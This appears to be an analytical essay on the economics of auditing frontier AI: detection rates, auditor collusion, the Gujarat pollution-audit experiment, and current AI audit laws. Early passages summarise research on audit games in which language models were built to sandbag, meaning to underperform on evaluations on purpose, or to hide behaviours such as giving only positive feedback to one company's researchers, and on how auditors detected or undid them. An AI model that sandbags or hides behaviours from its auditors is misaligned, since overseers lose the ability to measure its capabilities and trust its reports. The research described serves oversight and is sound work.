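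chance that both miss the fault = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two auditors each detect 40% of faults independently, 36% of faults escape both. Together they find 64%, which is more than the 61% required in the race model. If the correlation ρ between their detections is 0.5, they find only 52%, and if ρ is 1, the second auditor finds nothing that the first missed.

Adding more auditors of the same type doesn't solve the problem. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them gives less information than two independent auditors would. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, so even models from different companies share many errors.

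They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement, because it depends on values they assumed, including that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the model it audits. The games described above don't establish how many faults such an auditor would find. In AuditBench, a model from Anthropic audited versions of a model from Meta, so its results may overstate how often an auditor would find faults in a closely related model.

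A human who repeats the most important checks avoids errors caused by shared software. But the same cases can still be difficult for both people and machines. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A government that buys several audits should therefore give the auditors the same planted faults and see how often they all miss the same one.

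### What money can improve

More money can pay for repeated attempts, which roughly tripled the success rate of Anthropic's agents, and for better tools. One of the AuditBench behaviours was to give researchers from Anthropic, and no one else, only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, but with one of the other tools it discovered it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

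But giving an auditor a tool doesn't always improve its audits. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a simpler version of their best tool, the agent didn't use it at all in two-thirds of its attempts. Another tool, meant to make the audited models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have and cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Auditors need money to develop and test their methods as well as to acquire them, so a payment that covers only the cost of each audit may not be enough.

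The auditors in the sandbagging game would probably have done better with more time. They ran out before they could try their most useful method on every model and test. Taylor and colleagues later judged that this method would probably have exposed the second sandbagger and reduced suspicion of another honest model. They made that judgment after learning the answers, so it is weaker evidence than a success during the game.

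Some failures had little to do with resources. On the hardest AuditBench models, nine of 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best tool beat it by only about two percentage points. In the sandbagging game, the best method was to train a model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score jumped. This also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

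An auditor can sometimes deal with a fault without detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. An auditor could train every model this way and then measure how dangerous it is, without deciding which ones had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method to developers for now, but warn that models taught to underperform may be easier to restore than models that choose to. The method also did not work when the training examples came from a different type of test.

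If the best available methods find only 22% of faults, as on the hardest AuditBench models, paying auditors more won't deter companies in the running example. Planted faults can help a government tell whether pay is the problem. If well-funded auditors find a fault that poorly funded ones miss, better pay may be worth the money. If they all miss it, the government would do better to fund research into new methods or restrict systems that might have such a fault.

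## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that finds every planted fault may still keep quiet about a real one if the developer decides whether to rehire the auditor. Frontier developers mostly choose their own auditors, as companies do in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

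### Rewarding leniency without a bribe

A developer can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects the contract to last five more years. A critical report that ends the contract would cost the auditor $5 million in profit, even if nobody at the developer ever mentions renewal. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an AI auditor with four clients would lose a quarter of its business and have few other frontier developers to turn to.

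The reward can also be other work. Accenture, which owns Faculty, has many other consulting services to sell to Anthropic. A nonprofit that charges no fee still depends on the developer for early access to its next model. Individual auditors may hope for a better-paid job at the developer.

An auditor can favor a client without lying, by choosing a slightly easier test, accepting an explanation it might have questioned, or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Bazerman and other researchers, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, suggest that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, even an auditor who refuses bribes can be biased.

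### What an auditor's silence is worth

Bova's model leaves these rewards out. The preprint describes a market in which AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bova asks whether new audit firms could avoid being bought by AI companies. But the model simply matches companies with auditors. An auditor earns a fixed amount from its clients, which is included in its starting profit of 0 or −1 and doesn't depend on what it reports.

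The omission matters because the auditor's income is much smaller than the prize its clients are racing for. In the running example, the prize is worth 100 per round, and the government pays the auditor 1.2 for each company. A developer with a safe rival expects 50 if it is safe and 60 if it cuts corners without being caught, so an auditor that agrees not to look is worth 10 per round to the developer. By not looking, the auditor saves the cost gap of 1 but loses its payment of 1.2 when the government finds out. It therefore needs only slightly more than 0.2 to accept, and the developer could afford about 50 times that.

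An auditor that has already caught the developer can ask for more to stay silent. The developer expects about 33 if the auditor reports the developer and 60 if it doesn't, so the auditor's silence is worth about 27 to the developer.

Economists call such deals collusion. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information they pass on. In the usual kind of collusion, the supervisor hides what it has found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's 1986 model to include a second kind, in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They found that an employer can ignore this second kind if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Audits of frontier AI are expensive and often find nothing,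 so a government probably can't ignore it.

If the government discovers a miss with probability q, it can make a deal not to look unprofitable by penalising either side, because the developer and the auditor can compensate each other. In the running example, the deal stops paying when:

q × (auditor's payment + auditor's further penalty + developer's fine) is above cost gap + developer's gain = 1 + 10 = 11

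Without collusion, the expected loss only had to exceed the cost gap of 1. With collusion, a payment of 1.2 has to come with penalties of at least 9.8 if the government discovers every miss, and almost 109 if it discovers one in ten. Few auditors could pay that much, but a developer that has won the race probably could, so it makes sense to put most of the penalty on the developer.

Bounties have an advantage over vigilant payments once the auditor has found a fault. An auditor that hides the fault always loses the bounty, but it loses a vigilant payment only if the government finds out. A bounty of more than 27 would make reporting the fault more profitable than silence even if the government never discovered a miss. Becker and Stigler proposed letting enforcers keep the fines for a similar reason. But a bounty doesn't prevent a deal made before the audit, because an auditor that deters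 a developer from cutting corners never earns one.

A developer that can choose its auditor may not need a deal. If its rival is safe, it expects 60 with a low-quality auditor and 50 with a high-quality one. If its rival has chosen a low-quality auditor and cuts corners, it expects 30 by doing the same and 0 by being safe. So each developer chooses the low-quality auditor and gets 30, although each would get 50 if both used high-quality auditors. Developers therefore have a reason to support a law that takes the choice away from all of them.

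### The audit market in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such a law could work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required plants that might pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

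The court had foreseen some of the dangers. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

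Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these private audits, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
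| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges had experience auditing even dirtier plants but never audited the plants in the study, so they weren't checking their competitors' work.

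In the first year, every auditor received the same fee, with no specified penalty for inaccurate reports. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors of these plants had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay.

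### What auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

Most of the false readings were modest. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. The old system therefore produced careless audits as well as biased ones.

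Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. In the new system, this fell by 80%, to about 5%. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When they audited plants under the new system, they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within its limit than under the old one. This also makes it unlikely that auditors improved because they had more money or knew that researchers were watching, since either would have affected their work under both systems.

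### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To keep two experiments separate, they compared only plants that were not also in a study of government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged their waste water without further treatment, almost seven times the legal limit.

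Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution hardly changed, even though auditors had become much more honest in reporting it. Part of the average reduction comes from a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

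Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution. The estimated reduction is close to zero for the lower three-quarters of readings and grows towards the highest. As a result, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. When its inspectors found pollution less than 50% above the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. An honest report therefore made little difference to a plant slightly over the limit, but could lead to the closure of one far over it. Bova's race is similar, because a high detection rate deters companies only if the government slows the ones the auditor catches.

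Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefits of cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and include only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all four at once. The sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of them to fail on their own. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors get work even if a central pool paid their fees.

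The accuracy payments began a year later. During that first year, auditors' pollution readings in the new system fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the payments began, the readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The timing suggests that the payments made auditors more honest, though something else might have changed at the same time.

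There is also weaker evidence that the back-checks mattered. After the colleges re-measured a plant in the old system, its audit firm tended to report more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because it realised that somebody might check those too.

The higher fee alone can't have had much effect. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who had previously taken no measurements would spend an extra 26,000 rupees per audit to take them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Such an auditor could have made more money by accepting the higher fee and continuing to invent the numbers.

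Even the accuracy payments didn't cover the 26,000-rupee cost of honest work, since the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. The auditors probably also worried about losing their certificates or their place in the new system. That would explain why they had already improved in the first year, when inaccurate reports carried no stated penalty.

### How close this came to a vigilant incentive

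The second-year payments resembled a vigilant incentive in the most important respect, because they rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. An auditor received less if a back-check showed that its readings were wrong, and it could earn the full amount by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. Exaggerating pollution would presumably have lowered its score too, which would close the loophole in Bova's version that lets an auditor keep its payment by accusing everyone.

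The plants' situation also matched Bova's assumption that companies know how good their auditor is, because the regulator wrote to every plant in the new system to explain the changes.

But the Gujarat auditors competed for a fixed amount of money. The most accurate half received the highest rate and the least accurate quarter received the lowest, however accurate the auditors were as a group. Under a true vigilant incentive, the government would pay each auditor according to their own accuracy, regardless of how the others did. An inaccurate auditor in Gujarat also lost only a third of the top rate, whereas one in Bova's model loses everything.

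The task also differed, because Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure soot and mainly needed a reason to do it and report the result. The experiment supports the idea that better incentives can make auditors honest. It provides little evidence that vigilant payments would also lead auditors to invent better ways of finding faults, as Bova hopes and as AI auditors need to do.

### What happened to the reform

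Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit system in 2012 and issued the revised system in January 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the new rules called for auditors to be assigned at random, paid a fee fixed in advance and rechecked by academic auditors. India's national air-pollution programme later encouraged other states to copy the rules. 3ie documents their adoption but not whether pollution fell across the state. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

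In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors that keep only part of the reform. One rule requires random assignment, but another lets auditors accept work directly from the company behind a project. The ministry left audit fees to later guidelines. The rules prohibit auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit and from checking their own earlier work.

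Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) says that the national rules don't address the conflict of interest that arises from who pays the auditor, and that almost half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. A former chairman of one board told Mongabay that the authorities still have to act on the violations auditors report. The Gujarat results suggest that honest audits won't make plants much cleaner if the authorities don't act.

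### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

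Griffin and Tang studied how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that caused large losses in the 2007–8 financial crisis. One team dealt with clients and set the original ratings, and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the differences between the two teams' judgments predicted which ratings the agency later downgraded. The agency evidently had staff who could see the risk, but it left the original ratings to the team that dealt with clients.

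Neither study randomly changed who paid, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The agencies might have differed in other ways, and the monitoring team may have had more information. But both results are what one would expect if clients influence ratings, and they come from an industry of large firms with valuable reputations.

Reputation offers some protection. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. They also think that in a market with a few large auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation. But they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without government oversight.

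### The case for letting companies choose

Supporters of regulatory markets want AI companies to choose among licensed auditors. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety (2020)* argues that governments need to attract money and talent to AI regulation, and that markets are good at this. The government would still set the safety targets, so this would not be self-regulation.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that the government lacks technical knowledge, which is mostly held inside AI companies, and that its rules can't keep up with a technology that changes within weeks. They propose that several independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to check each kind of safety claim. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show the government that its methods were adequate and independent. It would lose the licence if its independence was compromised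 or its methods became obsolete. Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, drafted model legislation for such a system, so he has an interest in the proposal.

When developers choose their auditors, competition might well make audits cheaper and faster. If one auditor can test a model in two weeks and another needs six for the same result, a developer that chooses the first saves four weeks without making anyone less safe. A government office that assigns auditors at random gives the faster one no advantage. Developers may also know which auditors understand their systems and can be trusted with their secrets.

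But a developer can also save a month by choosing an auditor that does less. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. A minimum fee wouldn't solve this, because auditors could still compete by being lenient.

One lenient auditor is enough to cause the problem. Suppose there are ten licensed auditors, nine with a detection rate of 0.6 and one that finds nothing. If developers choose their own auditors, any developer that wants a lenient audit can get one. If the government assigns auditors at random, and developers must decide how safely to behave before they know who will audit them, each faces an average detection rate of 0.54. That is well above the 0.38 needed to deter developers in the running example, and it would stay above that threshold as long as at least two-thirds of the auditors had a detection rate of 0.6.

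Hadfield and Freedman rely on the government to remove lenient auditors by withdrawing their licences. This could work if the government could identify them, for example through back-checks or planted faults. But if it can't judge the quality of an audit, competition will reward whatever developers can judge. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because its audits have few buyers and their quality is hard to judge.

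### Random assignment when few auditors are competent

Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, while AI auditors are scarce and specialised. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biology, so sending it to look for deception would make no sense. A government would have to draw auditors at random separately for each kind of test, perhaps from only two or three candidates, and developers could often guess which one would be picked.

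A random draw can also pass over the best auditors. If only two of six candidates are competent, a draw picks a competent one a third of the time, while an honest official who knew the candidates well could pick one every time. Testing the candidates with planted faults before the draw would help, though a small test would sometimes exclude good auditors and admit poor ones.

Changing auditors also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn how the developer's systems work. If that takes three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments in complicated fields for this reason. A long assignment needn't make an auditor lenient if the developer can neither end nor renew it.

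Randomly assigned auditors can still hope for other contracts or a future job with the company they audit. A government could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, as India's national rules do, and ban individual auditors from working for those companies for two years after the audit. Each ban shrinks the pool of available auditors. If three groups can test a model for deception and one of them has helped the developer design its safety tests, only two are left to draw from. Some researchers will refuse to become auditors if it means giving up their most likely next employer.

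### Paying auditors from a levy or the state budget

A levy on developers would give auditors an income that no single developer could cut off. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run that rises with the computing power used and the estimated risk. Trout designed the fee to pay for disaster insurance, but a government could fund audits the same way. The money is available. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation and could pay the same amount into a shared fund.

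The levy has to be compulsory, because if developers could leave the fund, the largest contributor would have as much influence over the auditors as a client does. Somebody also has to set the fee for each audit without a market price as a guide. In Gujarat the researchers could add up the official charges for taking and testing samples, but there are no such charges for finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities. If the fee is too low, competent auditors won't take the work, and if there are only a few competent auditors, they can demand almost any fee.

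A levy changes who pays the auditor but not who chooses it. If developers still picked their auditors, an auditor would want to please the developer so that it would be picked again and paid from the fund. Gujarat's reform changed both who paid auditors and who chose them.

The government could also pay auditors from general taxation, as Bova assumes. This spares small developers a fee they might struggle to afford, but it makes auditors depend on politicians. A government that wants its own country's companies to win the race may prefer not to hear about problems that would slow them down. Like a private client, it can reward leniency by renewing contracts or punish strictness by cutting budgets. A levy that goes straight to an independent body is somewhat safer, because a government would have to change the law to stop the payments.

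### Letting an insurer choose

Insurers have their own capital at stake, as AI Frontiers argues, so they have reason to choose strict auditors. An insurer that hired auditors for several developers would also learn which auditors did good work, and could keep that knowledge from year to year.

Insurers still know too little to do this well. CSIS notes that insurers can't see which AI models their clients use or whether the safety measures the clients describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify such claims. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price the risk until the law makes clear who is liable for harm.

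Developers would still choose their insurer, so a lenient insurer could attract them just as a lenient auditor can, although the insurer would at least have to pay for some of its mistakes. A more immediate problem is that insurers would have to hire from the same few groups of competent auditors. If every insurer depended on METR's judgment of how dangerous a model was, one error by METR could lead them all to insure the same risk too cheaply.

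### Adding an independent check

If a government can't find enough auditors to replace the ones developers choose, it could still use a levy to pay for back-checks. Each developer would keep an auditor who knows its systems, but in one audit out of five, a second team that the developer didn't choose would repeat part of the work without warning. With 20 large audits a year, that would mean four back-checks, which a small field could probably manage.

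The second team would need its own access to the model, because a back-check that relied on the developer's files could repeat the first auditor's mistakes. It should also report to whoever pays it, and the developer should have no say in whether it gets more work. Two careful teams may still disagree about an AI model more often than two laboratories disagree about soot measurements. Before taking away an auditor's pay, the government would therefore have to look for a pattern, such as results more favourable than the second team's in nearly every check.

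## What present AI audit rules reward

Most rules for auditing AI date from 2025 and 2026, so few have had time to produce results, but the incentives they create are easier to judge. For each rule, the table shows whether a company has to accept an audit, who chooses and pays the auditor, what access the auditor gets, who re-checks the work, and what happens to an auditor who misses a fault. A dash means the sources named below describe no such provision.

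| Rule | Compulsory? | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who re-checks | What a miss costs the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for employers with covered hiring tools | Employer or software vendor | Whatever data they supply | City can investigate employers | Nothing |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Developer | None guaranteed | State can investigate auditors | Possibly its state credentials |
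| California, proposals of November 2026 | Yes | Developer, or the state assigns | "Sufficient" access | State sees unredacted findings | Possibly its licence |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Developer | – | – | – |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Developer | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer | – | Federal overseers receive reports | – |
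| EU code of practice | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Model access and adequate time | European Commission can test models itself | Nothing, but the developer risks a fine |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Company | – | – | – |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledge | Company | Negotiated | – | Possibly its future access |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

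Only New York City's law has much of a track record. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main task is a simple calculation:

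impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can keep using the tool without breaking this law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18, along with 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

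Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 also has more reason to decide that it is exempt, since a rejected applicant could use the published ratio in a lawsuit.

Ignoring the law also costs employers little unless the city enforces it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost about $547,000. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would skip it unless the chance of paying that fine was above roughly 4%.

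The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department's detection rate was about 6%.

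For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies thought they were exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. An auditor that pushed for better data would have annoyed its client without earning more.

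Better pay for auditors would not have made this law work, because most of the employers in the student survey never published an audit. Bova's model assumes that the government can make every company accept an audit, and New York shows how much the model's results depend on that assumption.

### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California AI laws on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, although the CBS News report on them is headlined *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. According to that report, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry can't be expected to grade its own homework.

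California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that requirement among the provisions dropped to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, the state doesn't require an outside audit even for a frontier model that can break into computers. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day after the auditor laws, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

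AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They must keep their records for at least ten years, and they may not check their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. Nobody may audit a subject they were responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. That last rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor but not those who move the other way, although an auditor already promised a job at the developer would presumably have a disqualifying interest.

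Under AB 1405, a confirmed violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the register and referring the auditor to the attorney general. These violations concern registration, independence and record-keeping, so an auditor can miss every fault in an AI system without breaking the rules.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. The executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the application rules forward to 1 May 2027. (The legal summary on Mondaq gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the opening of AB 1405's register.)

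The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results of the assessment. This is a sensible protection against a developer that offers a bonus for a clean report, but it also rules out bounties.

Unfortunately, it might also rule out vigilant payments. Suppose a contract made an IVO return its fee if it passed a model that later turned out to have a dangerous fault. An IVO that reported a fault would be sure to keep its fee, while one that issued a clean report might lose it. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against signing, even though the payment arguably depends on whether the result was correct, not on what the result was. Rahman's proposal to pay more for finding a planted fault than for correctly reporting none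 looks even harder to fit within the wording. The agency that writes the detailed criteria could settle the question by stating that payments for accuracy are allowed.

For now, an IVO's main risk is losing its designation. Under its procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list doesn't include missing a fault, though missing a serious enough one could count as evidence of incompetence.

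How much this threat matters depends on what the designation is worth. Suppose an IVO expects $10 million in future profits, and a thorough audit costs it $1 million more than a careless one. If losing the designation ended its business, a thorough audit would be more profitable as long as the state discovered and punished more than 10% of the faults that a careless audit missed. But nobody in California has to hire an IVO. If the firm could keep 90% of its profits as an ordinary registered auditor, the designation would be worth only $1 million, and the threat would barely work even if the state discovered every missed fault.

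The state will also struggle to discover problems that IVOs miss. SB 813 requires IVOs to report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what their audits found.

### The value of an audit in court

Developers may still buy audits to protect themselves against lawsuits. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq's summary, this means courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

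An early version of the bill was much more generous to developers. It would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bodies issuing the certificates would have had to withdraw them from systems that no longer met their requirements.

Dropping the presumption reduced the reward for finding a lenient certifier but didn't remove it. If certification had saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer could have afforded to pay a great deal for it. Under the weaker version, an audit worth $5 million in court is worth that much whether it costs $200,000 or $2 million, provided that both audits meet the standard. A thorough audit can even be worth less to the developer, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use its report of a serious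 fault that the developer hadn't fixed.

### What California's advisers proposed in November

In his executive order, Newsom also asked for stronger measures. According to Random Lengths News, these included placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that state law already requires. The state's Government Operations Agency published its response on 16 November, after consulting four outside experts.

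The recommendations would change most of California's answers in the table. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. Auditors would get sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News).

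CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the report also recommends that California consider having officials assign the audits. Gillian Hadfield, a leading supporter of regulatory markets, was one of the four experts. The recommendation suggests that support for letting companies choose their auditors has weakened even among people close to the idea, though it doesn't prove that Hadfield has changed her mind.

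One of the report's proposals could work against the others. It would fund a public computing cluster through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to the price of a $2 million audit but only $20,000 to that of a superficial $200,000 audit, making the superficial audit more attractive. A levy that didn't depend on the audit fee would avoid this.

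California's proposed power to shut down a model resembles the harshest penalty in Bova's race, which can deter companies from skipping safety work even if auditors catch relatively few of those that do. But the state would use this power only against an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and it would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked. A developer that only skipped safety work would probably face a milder penalty, so its auditor would have to be more likely to catch it for the penalty to deter it.

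None of these recommendations is binding. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an auditing institute, endorsed the Illinois bill.

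A compliance audit examines the developer's governance, so it may not reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer also picks the auditor. The revenue threshold spares small companies an expense they might not be able to afford. But in a race, a company below the threshold can cut corners without being audited, which pressures its larger rivals to do the same.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates help companies in court but don't fully protect them. The cap makes each approval more valuable, so an IVO has more to lose if its approval is revoked. It also makes revocation awkward, because removing one of five IVOs leaves developers with only four to choose from. Developers also need only one of the five to be lenient.

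The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit developers' risk management and report their findings to federal overseers, so a developer couldn't keep an unwelcome report to itself. But it could still hire a more agreeable IVO next time. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. In Gujarat, honest reports mainly changed behaviour at plants that had reason to fear closure, which supports her argument.

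### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and couldn't find one.

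The second exception is realistic when so few evaluators exist, but it rewards an unsuccessful search. A developer that offers a low fee and an inconvenient schedule may find no suitable evaluator. To limit this, the code includes an expectation that developers search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

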